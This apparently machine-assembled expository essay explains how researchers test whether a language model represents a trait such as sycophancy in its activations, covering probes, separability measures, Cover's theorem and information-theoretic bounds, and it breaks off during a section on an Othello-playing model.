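# Absence of separability: testing whether a language model represents a trait in its activations

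## What the test asks and what it reads inside the model

A separability test looks for a trait, such as sycophancy, in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The test compares the activations from texts that show the trait with those from texts that do not. If the two groups can be separated, the researcher has a first sign that the trait makes a difference to the model's internal state; otherwise, she has a null result.

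*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes sycophancy as favoring responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Suppose a researcher collects answers in which an assistant endorses whatever the user believes, and comparable answers in which it does not. She runs both sets through a model and plots the activations from one layer in two dimensions, and the two sets of points overlap.

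If the two groups of texts don't separate, the researcher can strictly conclude only that these texts, read at this layer and at these tokens, do not form two groups in the two dimensions of her chart. Researchers usually read the result a little more broadly, to mean that the trait is not represented in the layer and dimensions examined. Neither conclusion covers the whole model, and few researchers would stop there. She can repeat the test at another layer, read other tokens, write different texts, or change the algorithm that looks for a difference between the groups, and any of these changes may separate them. How much the null result shows depends on which change does so, and on what she meant by "represented".

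### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector kept for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

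$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention part of layer $k$, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. An activation is the value of $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer. In the usual text-generating model, attention doesn't use later tokens, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

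The entries of the vector are its dimensions. There is no reason to expect a single dimension of the residual stream to represent a concept such as sycophancy or French. Barez and colleagues note that no operation there singles out individual dimensions, so a concept may lie along any direction. A direction is itself a vector, a particular mixture of all the dimensions.

In a hypothetical test, the model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that each activation has 4,096 dimensions. Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has these sizes. The contrast set consists of 100 texts with the trait and 100 without it, otherwise as alike as the researcher can make them. If each text is 50 tokens long, the model computes 50 × 32 = 1,600 activations per text. A researcher who reads only the last token at one layer keeps one activation per text, which gives her 200 points in a space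 of 4,096 dimensions. Plotting them on a flat chart reduces each point to two numbers.

The collection method is her choice of texts and tokens, and the extraction method is the algorithm that turns the collected activations into a direction or a classifier. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) divide the procedure similarly in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and they attach a condition to each part. The texts must activate the concept in the model, which a dataset label does not guarantee. The extraction method's assumption about the geometry of the representation must also hold. If either condition fails, the test can give a null result even when the model represents the trait.

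### Why researchers look for a flat boundary

The geometric assumption behind most of this work is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the picture of a model adjusting sliders, one for each direction. In symbols, an activation is approximately a sum of directions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the text:

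$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i$$

When two texts are meant to differ only in the trait, subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the texts share. This leaves a multiple of the trait's direction, plus the effect of any other difference that the researcher failed to remove. Over the whole contrast set, the texts with the trait should therefore sit further along that direction than the texts without it. If the shift is large compared with the spread inside each group, a threshold on a weighted sum of the 4,096 dimensions will separate the groups. Such a threshold is a flat boundary, and groups that it divides are called linearly separable.

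To find the weights, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the label. Training the probe does not change the model. The standard reason for keeping the probe linear is that a more complex one may reach higher accuracy but risks inferring features that the network does not use (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*).

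In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, only five of them from before 2023. They separate a strong version, in which every feature the network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, transformers represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it doesn't specify which features are directions. So a researcher who fails to find a direction for sycophancy has not refuted the weak version, but she also cannot use it to argue that the direction must exist.

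Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is only well defined for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the colour of the stones from its activations. The probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which seemed to be evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers changed the labels from black and white to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of the model's seven layers. Sycophancy is a much vaguer label than the colour of a stone, so the researcher's category is at least as likely to differ from the model's.

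### The plots of layers 9 and 10

One early use of separability plots was to judge datasets, with the model largely taken for granted. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The contrast sets came from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer, so the two prompts differed in a single token. The researchers read the residual stream at that letter and averaged the difference over all pairs to get the direction.

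To see whether a dataset was likely to give an effective direction, the researchers projected its activations onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The points always separated by answer letter, A or B. If the dataset captured the behaviour, the researchers expected the points to separate also by whether the answer showed it.

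They tested seven behaviours, and this second grouping appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often abruptly. The clearest case is refusal, for which they had 408 questions. The chart for layer 9 of Llama 2 7B Chat shows no visible grouping by behaviour, but the chart for layer 10 shows one. Both charts use the same model, texts and token. A researcher who looked only at layer 9 would have recorded a null result for a trait that is clearly visible at layer 10.

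The contrast is striking, but it rests on a visual comparison of two 2D charts. Principal component analysis picks out the directions in which the activations vary most, so it could have missed a difference due to refusal at layer 9 if that difference lay along a direction with little variation. A probe with access to all 4,096 dimensions could have found it. The charts show the layer at which refusal became one of the largest differences among these activations, but it may have been readable at an earlier layer.

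*Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (Panickssery, 2023) had already included similar charts for sycophancy, with 500 points in each, for every layer of Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers began to cluster around layers 10 to 15, whereas the letters A and B separated from the first layer. The clusters were more distinct in the chat version, whose training included human feedback, than in the base model. In the base model, the same material clustered less well when the question offered a choice between agreeing and disagreeing than when it offered a choice between two statements.

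Panickssery advised researchers to check for such clusters before using a dataset for steering, which treats an overlap as a problem with the dataset. Someone searching a model for a trait tends to treat the same overlap as a problem with the layer and move on to the next one. The chart alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is at fault.

### Four claims in the word "represented"

A researcher who says that a trait is represented at some layer may mean that the activations contain information about it, that a simple classifier can read that information, that the information lies along one direction, or that the model uses it. Overlapping clouds of activations are evidence about all four claims, but much stronger evidence about some than others.

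Presence is the weakest claim and the hardest to refute. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to gather evidence about internal representations, points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains every later activation. The activations therefore cannot add information about the text, and researchers can only discover how the model organises the information already there. To deny presence, a researcher would have to show that no function of the activations, however complex, recovers the label. Neither a chart nor a linear probe comes close to showing this. For example, the model computes layer 10 from layer 9 alone, so whatever separated the groups at layer 10 in the refusal charts was already available at layer 9, either at the answer letter or at an earlier token from which attention retrieved it.

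The information is truly missing in one situation, when a researcher reads the activations too early. In the paired prompts of Contrastive Activation Addition, the text before the answer letter is identical in both versions, so the activations up to that point are identical too. A researcher who reads the token before the letter will get a perfect null result at all 32 layers, whether or not the model represents sycophancy.

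A null result bears most directly on whether a simple classifier can read the trait. By Lee and colleagues' formal definition, it can if some set of weights predicts the label, over a stated distribution of texts, with an error below a stated tolerance. A linear probe's failure on texts it was not trained on is evidence that no such weights exist, but it is not proof, since 200 texts may be too few to find weights that do exist.

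A linear probe for a yes-or-no label always produces a single direction, given by its weights, so finding one does not show that the model represents the trait along a single direction. The weights may simply add up several cues. Praise, agreement on politics and reluctance to correct an error could each have their own direction, and a mixture of the three might predict the label well without matching any one quantity in the model. If a researcher projects the activations onto a direction chosen in advance, such as the difference between the group means, and the groups overlap, another direction or a curved boundary may still separate them. Steering along one direction can push a model towards or away from refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete one.

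Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. Most of the literature on it addresses one half of the problem, which is that a probe can read information that plays no part in the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a case in Chameleon-7B, a model of width 4,096. A probe restricted to a single axis was informative across layers 0 to 15, but intervening along that axis had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe alone could not have identified.

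A probe that finds nothing at a layer does not show that the layer plays no part in the behaviour, because a model may depend on activations from which a probe recovers very little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects by replacing selected activations with those from another image. Replacing middle-layer activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes had found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer. The paper adds that the influential middle-layer activations may have been passing on intermediate signals and not the count itself. These results come from vision models on a narrow task, so they show that such a mismatch can occur but not how often it does in language models.

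## How separability is measured in one layer

To measure separability numerically instead of judging it by eye, a researcher keeps one activation per text from a single layer and splits the contrast set into two parts. She uses one part to choose a direction, then measures how well that direction separates the two groups in the other part.

Suppose the 200 texts of the hypothetical test form 100 pairs, each with one question and two answers, one sycophantic and one not. She might fit the probe on 80 pairs and score it on the remaining 20. Both texts of a pair must go to the same side of the split, because they share a question and most of their wording and so have similar activations. If she separates them, the probe can memorise the question together with the label of the text it was fitted on. It will then tend to mislabel the other text, which has the opposite label, and the score may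 fall below chance even though the model represents the trait. If a question appears several times with the same label, memorising it inflates the score instead.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 datasets in which each item contained a prompt and both answers. They divided the items in half, so both answers to a prompt stayed in the same half. Braun (2026), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also let no prompt appear in both parts. But these researchers used the second part only to test steering. They measured separability on the same activations from which they had derived the direction, which tends to overstate separability in a space of thousands of dimensions.

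### Scores along a direction

A direction $w$ turns each activation $h$ into a single score, $s = w \cdot h$. The simplest choice of $w$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$, where $+$ marks the texts with the trait. Braun rescales these scores so that the group means are $-1$ and $+1$, which makes datasets easier to compare.

Logistic regression, a common probe, instead chooses the weights that best predict the labels of the texts used to fit it. Linear discriminant analysis takes $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which gives less weight to directions in which each group varies widely. Both methods can separate groups that overlap when projected onto the line through their means.

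Once every text has a score, the discriminability index d′ compares the distance between the groups with the spread inside them:

$$d' = \frac{m^{+} - m^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^{+} + v^{-}\right)}}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the scores in each group. Braun takes the absolute value of the numerator, but keeping the sign is safer on held-out texts, because otherwise a direction that points the wrong way on them would count as a success.

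AUROC uses only the order of the scores:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

With 20 held-out texts in each group, there are 400 possible pairs of one text with the trait and one without it. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the text with the trait scores higher, with ties counting half. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of texts with the trait that score above a threshold against the share of texts without it that do, as the threshold varies, and the area under it gives the same value as counting pairs.

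If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. For other distributions, this formula may not hold. For example, a few extreme scores can change d′ considerably while hardly affecting AUROC.

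Both measures also miss differences that leave the typical score unchanged. Suppose every text with the trait scores close to 0, while half of the others score close to −1 and half close to +1. The groups don't overlap, yet d′ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. Braun defines two other measures that would detect the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, would be about 0.5 here. The overlap coefficient, the area shared by the two density curves, would be close to 0.

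d′ can also be calculated without choosing a direction. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives d′ in the full space as the Mahalanobis distance between the group means, $\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$. This is the highest d′ that any single direction can reach, and linear discriminant analysis would reach it if the researcher knew $\Sigma$. In practice, the researcher has to estimate $\Sigma$, and an estimate from 200 texts in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse without regularisation.

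### Why the fitting texts always separate

With fewer texts than dimensions, a researcher can nearly always find a flat boundary between her two groups, whatever the groups are. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives the classic result, a count of the ways a hyperplane (a flat boundary in any number of dimensions) can divide a set of points. The count assumes the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one.

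Cover gives the count for hyperplanes through the origin. Letting the hyperplane lie anywhere has the same effect as adding one dimension, so the number of labelings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a hyperplane can realise is

$$C = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

A straight line in a plane can produce all 8 labelings of three points. For four points the formula gives 14 out of 16, and if the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labelings that put opposite corners in the same group. Whenever $N$ is at most $d + 1$, the sum equals $2^N$, the total number of possible labelings. This is because the boundary has $d + 1$ adjustable numbers ($d$ weights and a threshold), and with no more points than that, the researcher can solve a system of linear equations to give every point the score she wants.

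In 4,096 dimensions, then, up to 4,097 texts can be separated under any labels. Her 200 texts will separate perfectly by sycophancy, but they would also do so if she had labeled them by coin toss. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) restate the result in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* and show how the guarantee weakens as the number of texts grows. Exactly half of all labelings are separable when there are twice as many points as adjustable weights, which here means 8,194 texts. In high dimensions, the share drops from nearly all to nearly none close to that number.

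Cover also considered whether a separated fitting set determines the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts it in the first group and another puts it in the second. As long as the fitting points don't outnumber the dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. The 160 fitting texts therefore don't determine the label of the 161st, and the probe's prediction depends on which separating hyperplane the algorithm returned. Cover's calculation concerns random labels and ignores any tendency of the points to cluster by category. Detecting such a tendency requires held-out texts, because a boundary that only fits the labels of particular texts will do no better than chance on new ones.

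### Measures that use no boundary

Some measures compare the groups without fitting a direction or a boundary. Bhattarai and Alhanai use a signal-to-noise ratio, which in their experiments was on the whole the best of four measures at predicting the success of steering:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^{2}}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^{+} + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^{-}}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of a group's variances over all dimensions. The denominator therefore includes spread perpendicular to $\mu$, which does not make the groups overlap. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracks a related score, whose square is twice this ratio, from layer to layer. He warns that such a score does not necessarily rise and fall with linear separability when the spread is uneven. In residual streams the spread is very uneven, because a few dimensions account for most of the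 trace.

A cluster index compares distances between individual points. One example is the Generalized Discrimination Value, or GDV, which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, proposed for comparing the layers of a network. It first rescales every dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation ½. For two groups it is then

$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left[ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar\delta_{+} + \bar\delta_{-}\right) - \bar\delta_{\pm} \right]$$

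where $\bar\delta_{+}$ and $\bar\delta_{-}$ are the average distances between two points of the same group, and $\bar\delta_{\pm}$ is the average distance between points of different groups. The value is 0 for randomly shuffled labels and about −1 for perfectly separated clusters.

Intermediate GDV values are hard to interpret. Schilling and colleagues illustrate the index with pairs of round clusters in a plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV is −0.72 when each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, and −0.14 when the standard deviation is 1. In the second case, d′ along the line between the centres is 1.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84, so the clusters are more separable than a GDV of −0.14 suggests.

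Plotting the first two principal components, as in the refusal charts, does not involve fitting a boundary either. The axes are the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of both groups combined, and the researcher uses the labels only to colour the points. This gives the plot an advantage over a fitted boundary, because a straight line in a plane can produce only 39,802 of the roughly $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ ways to divide 200 points into two labeled groups. A clean split on the chart is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, although it may reflect a difference between the groups other than the trait. An overlap is much weaker evidence, because, as Henry observes, the first component may follow the spread within the groups.

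### An example in which the measures disagree

In a simple example, activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed axes. Along the trait's axis, the group means differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.25. Along the other 4,095 axes, the groups have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.

Along the trait's axis, d′ is 1/0.25 = 4 and AUROC is about 0.998, so this one axis separates the groups almost perfectly. The signal-to-noise ratio is

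$$\frac{1}{2\,(0.0625 + 4095)} \approx 0.00012$$

and the GDV is about −0.00014. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the groups were the same.

The plot also fails to separate the groups. When the researcher pools them, the variance along the trait's axis is $0.25^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.3125$, where the second term comes from the distance between the means. Every other axis has a variance of 1, so the trait's axis ranks last among the 4,096 principal components, and the plot shows one cloud. For the axis to rank first, the means would have to be about 1.94 apart, a d′ of nearly 8.

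The d′ of 4 assumes, however, that the researcher knows which axis to use. Suppose she instead estimates the direction from 160 independent texts, 80 with the trait and 80 without it, by taking the difference between the two groups' means. On each of the 4,095 irrelevant axes, chance produces a small difference between the means, with a variance of 2/80 = 0.025. These differences add about 102 to the squared length of the estimated direction, while the trait contributes 1, so the direction is almost entirely noise. On the texts used to estimate it, the direction still gives a d′ of about 10, as it would if the trait made no difference at all. On new texts, d′ is about 0.1 and AUROC about 0.53.

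The signal-to-noise ratio has a similar problem when the group means are estimated from the same texts used to compute the ratio. With $n$ independent texts in each group, chance alone contributes about $1/n$, which is 0.0125 here. The trait would raise the measured value only to about 0.0126.

This example is extreme. In real activations, much of the variance lies in comparatively few directions, so d′ is less inflated on the fitting texts. Well-matched pairs also help, because what they share cancels out. But the example shows that a careful held-out test can give a null result for a trait that a single axis separates almost perfectly.

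### A cluster index against two probes

The same kind of disagreement occurs in a real model. In *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025) used BERT to examine two English constructions that look alike, phrasal verbs such as "give up" and prepositional verbs such as "look at". BERT is an older language model with 12 layers and a width of 768. Its attention runs in both directions, so the activation at "give" can include information from the "up" that follows it.

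The researchers used 5,135 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British texts. They trained two probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, on 3,990 of the sentences and tested them on the other 1,145. They split the sentences by verb, so that no verb in the test set had occurred in training. This follows the same principle as keeping pairs together and prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising individual verbs. In 768 dimensions, 3,990 sentences are far too many for Cover's count to guarantee a boundary.

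At the main verb's token, logistic regression and the support vector machine both reached an accuracy of 0.99, at layers 6 and 8 respectively. With activations averaged over the whole sentence, their best accuracies were 0.85 and 0.84. The GDV stayed close to zero throughout. Its strongest values at the verb's token were −0.049 and −0.048, at layers 3 and 4, where logistic regression was near its weakest, at 0.80 to 0.84. If the GDV had agreed with the classifiers, it would have fallen as accuracy rose, giving a strong negative correlation across layers. The correlations were slightly positive for the verb's token, at 0.32 and 0.26, and negative for whole sentences, at −0.44 and −0.52. None of the four was statistically significant.

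Both probes draw flat boundaries, and if a flat boundary sorts 99 per cent of the test sentences correctly, the two categories are very nearly linearly separable. This does not fit Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that the categories may be separable only by a non-linear boundary, which the probes could detect and the GDV could not. More likely, the GDV is close to zero because it averages over all 768 dimensions, most of which may have little to do with the type of verb. If the groups separated perfectly along one axis and the other 767 varied independently, the GDV would be only about −0.001, so −0.049 is sizeable by comparison.

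The probe accuracies also need some caution because the 1,145 test sentences contain only nine different verbs. Logistic regression scored 0.87 on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. At that stage the vector for "give" cannot reflect the particle that follows, so some of the probes' success must come from the verbs themselves or their positions in the sentence. The study is good evidence that a linear probe can be accurate even when the cluster index is near zero, but weaker evidence that BERT represents the grammatical distinction itself.

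### Reading a low value

A value near chance has a different meaning for each measure:

| Measure | What a value near chance suggests | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| d′ or AUROC along a direction fixed in advance | The groups have similar typical scores along that direction | Another direction separates them, or they differ in spread or shape |
| AUROC of a fitted probe on held-out texts | The fitting procedure found no flat boundary that carries over to new texts | A flat boundary exists but the texts were too few to find it, or only a curved boundary works |
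| Signal-to-noise ratio | The distance between the means is small compared with the total spread | The groups separate along a direction with little spread |
| Cluster index | Texts of the same group are, on average, hardly closer together than texts of different groups | A few dimensions separate the groups and the rest hide it |
| Plot of two principal components | The trait is not among the largest sources of variation | The groups separate along any of the other components |

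The held-out score of a fitted probe is the strongest evidence of the five against a readable difference, because the probe can use every dimension and testing it on new texts shows whether its boundary fits only the old ones. If the probe cannot separate its own 160 fitting texts in 4,096 dimensions, the researcher should suspect her procedure before drawing any conclusion about the trait. Cover's result guarantees that a boundary exists if the activations are in general position, so either strong regularisation kept the probe from finding it or the activations were not in general position. The second can happen when she reads the activations of paired prompts before the point where the prompts differ.

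## What a failed linear test rules out

If a linear probe does no better than chance on new texts, even when trained on so many that sampling error is negligible, then the two groups of texts have the same average activation, or nearly the same. The groups may still differ in other ways, and a nonlinear probe can easily find some of these differences.

### The theorem on equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), which develops a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves the underlying theorem. The theorem compares linear predictors, which turn an activation $h$ into a prediction $b + w \cdot h$, with constant predictors, which make the same prediction for every text. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, given the true label. The theorem covers convex losses, for which the loss of the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.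 Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, is convex.

For two groups, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid +] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid -]$$

so the group means must agree in every dimension.

If both groups have the same mean activation, some constant predictor does at least as well as any given linear one. Suppose each activation is replaced with the mean of its group. Because the predictor is linear, its prediction at the mean is the group's average prediction, and because the loss is convex, the expected loss does not rise. The two means are equal, so every text now gets the same prediction.

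For the converse, cross-entropy is enough. Let $p$ be the share of texts with the trait. The best constant predictor gives every text the probability $p$, and at that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is again the difference between the group means. Unless $\mu$ is zero, a small step of the weights along $\mu$ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant one.

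The mean activations of two different groups of texts are almost never exactly equal. A researcher can conclude from a well-powered null result only that the means are close together relative to the spread within each group.

She can't rule out a flat boundary that does better than chance, because neither accuracy nor AUROC is a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when the means are equal. Suppose nine in ten texts with the trait score 1 along some direction, the tenth scores −9, and every text without the trait scores 0. Both means are 0, yet AUROC is 0.9, and with groups of equal size a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of the texts correctly. Logistic regression would miss this boundary, because the few texts at −9 would add too much to its loss. Equal means rule out only a perfect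 flat boundary, because the means would differ if every text with the trait scored above the threshold and every other text below it.

### Groups that differ although their means agree

Sycophancy could easily produce equal means. A model might represent the user's politics along one axis, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the answer's politics along another. If an answer counts as sycophantic when the two match, the sycophantic texts form clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is an exclusive-or rule, because the answer departs from the user's view when exactly one of the two is on the right.

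If all four kinds of text are equally common, both group means are (0, 0), and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. The best flat boundary cuts off one corner of the square and classifies 75 per cent of the texts correctly. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 for every sycophantic text and −1 for every other text, so a probe that can multiply them separates the groups perfectly.

A linear test can detect the difference once the researcher holds one cue fixed. Among right-leaning users alone, the two groups lie at opposite ends of the second axis. He et al. found a related effect in image models. They removed one attribute of face photographs from the activations using LEACE, which makes the group means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Classifiers could still detect that attribute among photographs that shared a second one. The researchers tested 85 pairs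 of attributes and found this leakage in all four models.

Groups can also have the same centre but different spreads. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for texts without the trait and 3 for texts with it. AUROC is 0.5, because a text with the trait is as likely to score above a text without it as below. Yet assigning every score above 2 to the trait correctly classifies 98 per cent of the texts without it and 25 per cent of the texts with it, or about 61 per cent overall. Using distance from zero instead of the raw score raises the AUROC to 0.80, and a threshold near 1.57 on that distance gives an accuracy of 74 per cent.

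Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that researchers should expect such arrangements. A network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras must usually make the four species linearly separable in its last hidden layer. Nothing in its training requires the striped animals to end up on one side of a flat boundary and the plain ones on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore ask only that examples of a concept form clusters of their own, which may lie far apart. At any point in activation space, they define the concept's density as the average similarity to examples with the concept minus the average similarity to examples without it:

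$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^{-})$$

Here $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function whose value increases as two points get closer. A positive density suggests that the point belongs to the concept's region. In practice, they draw the region's border with a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel, which avoids comparing each new point with every example. They report that these regions describe the layout of concepts substantially more accurately than linear classifiers do. By their standard, the four political clusters encode sycophancy well.

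The theorem on equal means also helps compare such probes, since it holds for any fixed list of quantities computed from the activation. If the researcher adds all squares and products of the dimensions, the enlarged probe fails exactly when the groups have the same means and covariances. This probe can therefore detect the exclusive-or rule and the unequal spreads. With a Gaussian kernel, the density above is zero everywhere only if the two groups have identical distributions. Richer probes need more data, however. An activation with 4,096 dimensions has 8,390,656 squares and products, so with 200 texts she would have to discard most dimensions first and might lose the trait in the process.

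### Why the information is rarely missing

A stronger probe can recover more, but how much is there to recover? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The data-processing inequality implies that the activations cannot carry more information about the label than the text does. If every text also has its own distinct activations, one can in principle recover the text from them, so they carry exactly as much information about the label as the text. In that case, if a reader can tell from the text that an answer is sycophantic, no probe is needed to show that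 the activations contain that information.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs produce different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for text-generating transformers with smooth components and exact arithmetic, except at rare settings of the weights. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing those settings, and gradient descent does not reach them. The proof concerns the last token's activation. Rounding the weights, or giving two tokens the same starting vector, can still make different prompts share an activation. The paper therefore also reports billions of comparisons in six models, which found no two prompts with the same activation.

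So the last token's activation almost certainly identifies the whole prompt, and some function of that activation recovers any label that depends only on the prompt. But that function may be hard to find. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty of reconstructing a text from its activations as one of computing the answer efficiently, since only one text fits.

A failed probe can't show that the information is missing, because a probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ only gives a lower bound:

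$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For a balanced yes-or-no label, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe at chance has a cross-entropy of 1 bit or more, so the researcher learns only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true.

Attention can add information about the label to a single token's activation from one layer to the next, although the activations of all tokens taken together cannot gain any, by the data-processing inequality. Suppose every text in the contrast set ends with a full stop. In a model such as Llama 2, which does not add the position to the starting vector, that last token starts with the same vector in every text, so a probe on it must fail. One layer later, attention may have added enough information from the preceding text for a probe to succeed.

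### Information a restricted classifier can use

If the information is nearly always there, a useful null result has to concern something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

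$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any classifier in the family achieves with access to the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$. If the family contains every possible classifier, the usable information equals the mutual information. If the family contains only logistic regressions, the usable information is zero exactly when the group means are equal, by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues.

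Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a classifier built for ordinary language gets almost nothing from the message until it is decrypted. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, computing a new feature only makes existing information easier to use. A language model's layers can likewise make information easier for a linear probe to use. However, Belrose and colleagues note that activations could, in the worst case, hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe of any kind would recover.

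Researchers can estimate usable information with guarantees that they lack for mutual information in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term for the complexity of the family plus

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. For small contrast sets it is loose. With 200 texts, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone is 0.35 nats, half of the 0.69 nats (1 bit) in a balanced yes-or-no label.

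### The Othello board

The Othello result mentioned earlier began as a null result for linear probes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 on 20 million computer-generated games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before.

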